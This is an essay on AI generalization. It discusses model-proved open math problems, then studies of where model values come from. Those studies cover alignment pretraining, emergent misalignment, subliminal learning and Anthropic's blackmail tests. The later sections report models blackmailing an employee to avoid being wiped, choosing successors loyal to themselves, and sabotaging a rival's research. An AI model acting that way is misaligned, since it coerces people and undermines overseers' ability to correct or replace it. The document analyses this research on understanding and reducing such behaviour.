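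However, the calculation depends on how many skills each passage demonstrates. A passage that demonstrates ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, so 10 billion such passages could cover up to 31 percent of all sets of five. The argument holds again for sets of six, because the same passages could cover at most 0.15 percent of them.

A more serious objection is that some combinations differ little from others. A model that has combined irony with rhyme may not need to learn anything new to combine irony with alliteration. Suppose the 1,000 skills fall into 50 groups of 20, and a model can swap any skill for another in the same group. There are only about 2.1 million ways to choose five different groups, so the corpus could contain each one nearly 5,000 times. The model would still be generalizing when it swapped one skill for another, but it wouldn't have to work out how to combine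 skills of five different kinds.

The skills may also not interact. A model could write five sentences for the umbrella advertisement and use one skill in each, making the combination little more than a list. A tight length limit makes it harder to keep the skills separate. A mathematical proof makes it harder still, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

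No document can contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. This makes open problems better than private tests, whose answers someone could leak. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark that Epoch AI uses to track AI's ability in mathematics and that consists entirely of open problems.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts completely solve 63 percent of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. The complete solutions therefore cover about 6 percent of the problems the model tried. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. OpenAI's *Sharing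 AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, though the zeta result required a different procedure.

On November 24, OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many edges one has to follow to get from one corner of a polytope to another, where a polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has 6 faces in 3 dimensions, and any two of its corners are at most 3 edges apart. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions never needs more than *n* − *d* edges. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010 that needs about 1.05 times that number. This left open whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* is always large enough. OpenAI's model proved that none is, and the proof has been checked with the proof checker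 Lean.

There is unusually good evidence that nobody knew whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, writes that experts disagreed about whether it was true and that most wouldn't have bet either way. A model had an even chance of guessing that the conjecture was false, so the answer alone would have meant little. But the model could not have guessed a 57-page proof, and it had no existing proof to copy.

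The third example is the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator maps each vector in a space to a vector in the same space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all of its vectors inside it. For instance, when three-dimensional space rotates about an axis, the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, here assumed to be complex and separable) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Anthropic's Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none, and Anthropic published the five-page proof on December 2.

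The existing literature would have been a poor guide to the answer. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) mentions two preprints from 2023 that claimed to prove the opposite. But in the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces.

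### Which steps were already known

If a model produces the first proof of a theorem, it didn't copy the whole argument, but it may have copied many of the steps. Someone has to compare the proof with earlier work to find out which steps are new.

This comparison is easier because Claude's paper credits earlier work by OpenAI's model. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Claude was already working on the problem on November 5 when it read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which stay fixed under every operator that commutes with the original one. An operator can have no hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI's model had solved an easier problem.

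Both constructions build an operator out of blocks. OpenAI's model kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. Claude instead coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations, and it had a proof nine days after reading OpenAI's construction. The coupling is the new step, at least compared with that construction. Claude read the construction while working on the problem, so even a complete search of its training data might not have found everything it drew on.

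Other developers' results also mix old and new steps. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down in finite time, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones"* (2026) reports that the company then corrected itself to acknowledge the contribution of mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who say the method is theirs. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta manuscript contains a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

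In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The commentator vzocca argues in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the disproof was already known and only the combination was new. If so, the disproof is a real example of what the combinatorial argument describes. It also avoids the objection about interchangeable skills, since mathematicians had known the techniques for years and nobody had combined them.

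The people who run the model can also supply known steps. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it asked the model to do for the Hirsch disproof or how much its researchers steered the work. If the prompt suggested the right construction, the theorem would still be true, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

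### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

Solving an open problem is good evidence of generalization only if nobody has already published a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the online list of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (quoted in Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. The executive who made the claim deleted his post, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). Bloom later helped verify the unit-distance disproof, which was new.

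The mistake was easy to make because "open" on Bloom's list meant only that nobody had recorded a solution there. At the end of October 2025, the list marked 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) presents the ten finds as results of a literature search and explains that Erdős's problems are scattered over many disorganized sources. Mathematicians have wasted a lot of effort on problems that others had already solved.

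There have been other similar cases. Novaknown reports that Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, 14 of which were already in earlier papers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that counted 13 problems as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature.

The same survey counts entries in a public wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to June 2026. In about 60 cases, AI found a solution without significant human help and nobody has identified comparable earlier work. In about 25 more, someone found comparable work only afterward. Later searches have therefore found related literature for nearly 30 percent of the results that could have seemed new at first, and further searching can only raise that share for these results.

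These rates shouldn't be applied to famous problems. Few people may be following an obscure Erdős problem, and its solution could go unnoticed for decades in a paper about something else. Many specialists had worked on the Hirsch and invariant subspace problems, and they would very probably have noticed a correct solution. The 372 problems in OpenAI's October release vary in how much attention they had received, so the evidence that nobody had solved them is stronger for some than for others.

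### Looking for earlier work

A search for earlier work usually starts with papers that cite the original problem. But a paper that solves a problem may not mention it, because the author proved a more general theorem or used another field's terminology. Word matching will miss such a paper, just as it misses semantic duplicates. Language models are good at this kind of search, as GPT-5's ten finds showed, and the Erdős wiki records about 80 AI-assisted searches. Specialists can add what they remember from talks and unpublished notes. Even a thorough search covers only what people have written down, so it misses any attempts the model itself made during training.

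Proof checkers can't show whether a proof is new. Lean accepts any proof whose steps follow from the axioms and earlier steps, even one copied from a 1970 journal. It also checks only the theorem stated in the file. In OpenAI's October release, about 38 of 290 Lean files didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed, according to Novaknown. Someone has to compare the two statements. Go Check Yourself did this for Claude's counterexample and confirmed that the Lean theorem is about Hilbert spaces, so Claude hadn't just reproved Enflo and Read's known results about Banach spaces.

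Judging how much of a proof is new also requires reading it. In November 2026, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six proof checkers have accepted it. No human has read it, so nobody can yet tell which of its ideas were already in the literature.

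## Showing where a model's values came from

In a 2025 Anthropic test, a Claude model handled email for a fictional company. The emails revealed that an employee named Kyle was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Models in this position sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the wipe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where this behavior came from.

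A value is a stable tendency to choose one kind of outcome over others. To show that a model has a value its training data didn't teach it, a researcher has to establish the same five things that Pullum and Scholz asked of linguists. Even the first, what the model has acquired, is hard to establish. One model that resorted to blackmail reasoned that its purpose was to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so once decommissioned. The blackmail fits a tendency to protect itself, but also a tendency to pursue its assigned goal by any means. If the replacement would serve the same goal better, only a model that values its own survival would resist, so that case would distinguish the two.

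The researcher must also say which examples were missing, show that the model was never trained on them, and explain why it would have needed them. The need for examples is hard to establish in the case of self-preservation, because a model that can plan may work out that it can't reach a goal if someone deletes the model first. Finally, the model must show the value in more than one scenario despite the missing examples.

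### Three claims about what was missing

Someone who says that a value wasn't in the training data may be making any of three claims:

- Nothing in post-training showed or rewarded it.
- Nothing in any stage of training showed or rewarded it.
- The training data described it, for example in stories, but never presented it as the way the model should behave.

The second claim is false for self-preservation. People in novels, memoirs and news reports fight to stay alive, and so do computers in science fiction, such as HAL 9000. Any model trained on ordinary text has therefore been trained on many examples of self-preservation.

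The first claim could be true, but to show this, a developer would have to check more than the human-written examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that is interrupted halfway through a task usually gets no score for it. Training could therefore reward avoiding interruptions even if no example mentions survival.

The third claim needs the same check. It also does not explain how a description became the model's own tendency to act as described. Researchers can study this by changing the descriptions and retraining the model.

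### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out text about AI, removing any document that contained a term like "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that mentioned an intelligent machine along with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The filter caught 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents and 7.9 percent of the midtraining documents, including a news article about a public discussion of the ethics of military AI. They replaced the removed documents with repeats of others.

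The training data for two other models kept all the text about AI and added synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and other documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One set of documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving as their developers intended (aligned behavior), and the other showed them deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding being shut down (misaligned behavior).

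The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on articles and similar material on AI safety, and the other 1,503 based on textbook chapters. The researchers generated synthetic documents only for the article-based questions.

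| Percent of misaligned choices | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9 | 6 |
| Misaligned documents added at the end | 74 | 68 |
| Aligned documents added at the end | 1 | 1 |

The filtered model chose the misaligned option on 31 percent of the questions, but this doesn't show that 31 percent of misaligned behavior has some source other than text about AI. Tice and colleagues presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time. The filtered model might firmly prefer the misaligned option on 31 percent of the questions and the aligned one on the other 69 percent. But it might also prefer the aligned option on 38 percent and guess on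 the remaining 62 percent, which would produce the same result without the model ever preferring a misaligned action.

Answers to individual questions could help separate these possibilities, because a model with a preference should pick the same action when the options are given in reverse order, while a model that guesses often won't. If some of the 31 percent are real preferences, they could come from text about AI that the filter missed, from writing about people who lie or cling to power, or from wording that makes one option sound more natural.

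The unfiltered model's 45 percent is also hard to interpret because it is close to what guessing would produce. This model had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first, which pulls a score toward 50 percent. If the same tendency had led the filtered model to pick the first option 60 percent of the time, its score would have risen by about 4 points, more than a quarter of the gap between the two models.

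The comparison has other weaknesses. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind. The unfiltered model's pretraining came from O'Brien and colleagues' earlier work on filtering out dangerous biology. Tice and colleagues also didn't train a model with a random 9 percent of its documents deleted, though Misra and Mahowald used a similar control when they deleted grammatical constructions. The result suggests that ordinary text about AI makes a model's choices worse, but more training runs are needed to be confident.

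The evidence from added documents is stronger. Aligned documents lowered the rate at which the model chose the misaligned option to 9 percent, far below what guessing would produce. Misaligned documents had little effect when the researchers spread them through all of training, but a large effect when they were saved for an extra billion tokens at the end, half of them from synthetic documents. The resulting model chose the misaligned option 74 percent of the time, which shows a clear preference. The documents only described what other AI systems did and never told the model what to do.

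However, each set contained about 2,800 documents for every article question, describing AI systems in similar situations. Many of these documents nearly duplicate the test questions in meaning. The textbook questions avoid that problem, but the same model wrote them in the same format about the same dangers. On a broad personality test, the aligned documents lowered scores for ruthlessness and manipulation but barely changed traits such as openness and conscientiousness. Classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, worked much less well than documents about the tested dangers.

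### From description to disposition

The models still differed after post-training. Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models on the same example conversations and preference pairs from Olmo 3's data, then asked the article questions again with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, the filtered model 28 percent, and the model trained with aligned documents throughout 9 percent.

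The misaligned documents had opposite effects depending on when the model was trained on them. The model whose training included them throughout ended at 21 percent, well below the unfiltered model, while the one trained on them at the end finished at 43 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. If so, descriptions of bad behavior can help a model avoid it, and counting them in a corpus won't predict the model's values.

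In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's statement of how its model should behave, before fine-tuning them. Two models trained on documents about different specs could end up with different values even after identical fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples can't explain that difference, though they may still have been necessary for either value to appear.

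Kutasov and colleagues think that the blackmail also began with descriptions in the pretraining text. They considered three explanations: Anthropic's training for good behavior might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, training for other abilities might have generalized badly, or safety training might have had gaps where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favor the third because almost all the safety examples were ordinary chats, while in the blackmail test the model used tools on its own. In their view, the model treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction would. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

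In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage a rival's cancer research. It behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had changed the character called Claude more than the model's general expectations about AI. Further training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI also reduced misaligned behavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

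But a fix that works doesn't show what caused the problem. Stories about good AI might reduce blackmail whether the model had learned it from fiction or from reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning wasn't the cause, because misalignment fell during it. Yet the runs they describe used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so they provide little evidence about whether training on programming or other tasks had made misalignment worse. Deleting the science fiction and retraining would be a more direct test, and Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to that.

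Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Together with positive stories, a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Across many experimental models, those that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less often, although a model could in principle recite the constitution without following it. The models still gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". In those cases, the model had learned a description of Claude without fully adopting it.

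### Taught or elicited

When a trait appears during post-training, the examples may have taught it to the model, or they may have elicited it, meaning that the model already had the tendency and the examples only made it appear by default. Even if post-training contains no direct examples of an elicited trait, the model may have learned it in pretraining or midtraining rather than invented it.

In July 2026, researchers tried to remove traits from a model by deleting the training examples that had produced them. They took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of one of its post-training datasets. This gave the model habits such as presenting both sides of an issue, using bold type, refusing some requests and telling upset users "your feelings are valid".

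For each trait, they ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, using four kinds of method: influence functions, a language model that read and scored every example, and two methods based on the model's activations (its internal state while it processes a text). They then deleted the top 10 percent of examples, fine-tuned again from the same starting point and counted how often the trait appeared. For most traits, this reduced the trait no more than deleting a random 10 percent did, and deleting 25 percent was no more effective than random deletion either. Fine-tuning on only coding problems or only reasoning problems also brought out most of the traits.

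Refusal was the exception. Deleting the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding such examples to the coding problems brought it back. Refusal seems to depend on a limited set of examples that a researcher can find.

To check that their methods could work, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model fine-tuned on this mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7 percent of unrelated questions. They then deleted half the examples, choosing them in different ways.

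| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to delete | Reckless examples among them | Misaligned answers afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The control shows that the judge can find openly harmful examples. Influence functions did little better than random choice even on the control, so their failure on the other traits isn't surprising. The control is also an easier problem, because half the examples caused the behavior and the researchers deleted half the data. With random deletion, about 3,000 reckless examples remained, and the model kept roughly three-quarters of its misalignment. If 2,500 examples are enough to teach a trait and 10,000 of the 25,000 contain it, deleting the top-ranked 10 or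 25 percent of the data would fail to remove the trait even if the ranking were perfect.

The researchers see two possible explanations for their main result. The traits may come from faint signals spread across so many examples that no filter can remove them all. Or they may already be present after midtraining, so that any examples that make the model act as an assistant elicit them. Olmo 3's midtraining data did include assistant conversations, from a collection that its developers later reused in post-training.

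Two further tests mostly support elicitation. In the first, the researchers took answers that showed a trait, cut them off just before the trait appeared and let the midtrained model continue. For most traits, the model's continuation showed the trait too. In the second, they started from a version of Olmo 3 without midtraining. Training on a narrow set of problems reproduced less of the full set's effect than it had with midtraining, as we would expect if the traits came from midtraining and later training only elicited them.

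But telling users that their feelings are valid didn't fit this pattern. The first test suggested that fine-tuning had taught this trait, as it did for refusal, yet deleting the top-ranked examples didn't remove it. Teaching spread across many examples explains this trait better, so the two explanations needn't apply equally to every trait.

The experiment was small, with 100 test questions for each trait, and the fine-tuned model acted like an assistant in only 49 percent of its answers, compared with 98 percent for the published Olmo 3 model. The researchers reported that removing bold type from training examples didn't stop the model from using it, but someone who quickly tried to repeat this found that removing it from the right examples did help.

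### Values learned from unrelated examples

The reckless financial advice in the control is a case of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it misaligned in ways unrelated to those examples. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sports. One model trained on the financial advice recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

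None of the fine-tuning examples was about ruling the world, so this opinion is absent from post-training in the sense of the first claim. But like this opinion, the assistant's answers in those examples are all harmful. A model could fit them by learning "give bad financial advice" or the broader rule "be harmful". The broader rule also covers politics, much as the main-clause rule covers questions a child has never heard.

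The broader rule presumably draws on what the model already knows about harmful people. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. This supports the view that fine-tuning elicits knowledge the model already had, though the prediction could also work because some questions invite bad answers from any model.

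Tice and colleagues' models test the same point by removal, since one was trained on almost no text about AI. That model still became misaligned after the narrow fine-tuning, as did the other three, including the one trained on the aligned documents. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't seem to depend on stories about evil machines, and text about harmful humans may be enough. The values instilled by the aligned documents also weren't very stable, since fine-tuning on a little bad medical advice could displace them.

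In subliminal learning, the training examples have no visible connection to the trait at all. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
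3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these number lists.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student names cats more often than it did before. Reading all 10,000 lists, or searching them by wording or meaning, would turn up no mention of a cat. But the lists caused the preference, because the instruction given to the teacher had slightly changed which numbers the teacher chose. Inspecting the training data is therefore not enough to show that a value wasn't in it.

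*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the numbers carry the trait. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which the researchers measured as the average difference between its activations with that instruction and with a neutral one. Training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly learned the trait. Adding the direction to a model that had never trained on the numbers produced the trait.

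This suggests that the numbers only elicit something the student can already represent. In one model, adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't make the model favor those animals, and students didn't learn to prefer them from numbers either. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a different kind of trait. It trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the output of a small random network, which the student couldn't do. After training on the teacher's answers to general questions, the student could partly do it too. A model can't already have known the output of an arbitrary network, so this must be teaching rather than elicitation.

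However, subliminal traits may be too fragile to count as values. Nief and colleagues found that the traits appear with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, but not when training adjusts the whole model. Blank and colleagues also saw them only with LoRA. The traits also depend on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the test used the same standing instruction as its training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud ..."), but in only 13 percent when there was no standing instruction.

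Exactly what the student acquires is also uncertain. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher might have learned to like owls or only to mention them. Using a teacher that hates owls could help distinguish the two, because a student that had learned only to mention owls might still praise them. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss the effect.

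Most of these experiments use a teacher and student made from the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can also pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad range of questions. This matters because developers often train on text that other models wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden trait scored each answer once. The student acquired the trait even though it never saw any text from the judge. To rule out this source, a developer would have to keep the scores as well as the text and know something about the judge.

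### Testing whether a value generalized

Developers usually want the opposite, a good value that extends beyond the examples they wrote. Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on examples that closely resembled the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competitor, and trained models on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do so. They then tested the models on blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

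| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| AI declines a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the most interesting examples, the model advised a user who could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The model faced no temptation of its own and used no tools. This small set worked as well as a set of texts 28 times its size about AI systems in situations like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 percent.

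The model trained on the advice examples also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit. Training on examples that resembled the test had lowered the test score without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model's values.

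Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the other account from Anthropic, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalized poorly, and they tried many datasets before finding ones that did better. Choosing among many datasets by their test scores inflates the winner's score, just as choosing among versions of a model by their scores on a private test does, so the 1 percent calls for some caution. The audit is better evidence if it played less part in the choice.

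Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer conversations and on larger models. But these problems already have good benchmarks, and a developer can't select a method by its effect on a failure nobody has thought to measure.

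As with addition, whether advice about dilemmas is direct evidence depends on the question. It is fairly direct evidence that blackmail is wrong, but indirect evidence of how a model should act when someone is about to wipe it. A test can therefore show that a model applied a principle in a new kind of situation, even if its training data stated the principle many times.

To show that a model learned a value rather than a narrower rule, the test has to include cases where the two would lead to different choices. In Kutasov and colleagues' first set of examples, the right choice for the AI was always to avoid a drastic action. A model could learn from these examples to be honest, or it could learn to avoid drastic actions. More scenarios of the same kind would not show which it had learned. A better test would make the drastic action the honest one. For example, the model might discover that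 its own safety report was wrong, and that correcting the report would halt production and lead the company to replace the model.

The test should also vary the circumstances that the training examples share. If every example was a chat, some tests should involve tools, and if the AI was always called Claude, some should use another name. Changing one circumstance at a time shows which ones the behavior depends on. The student that preferred wolves would have failed such a test once its standing instruction changed.
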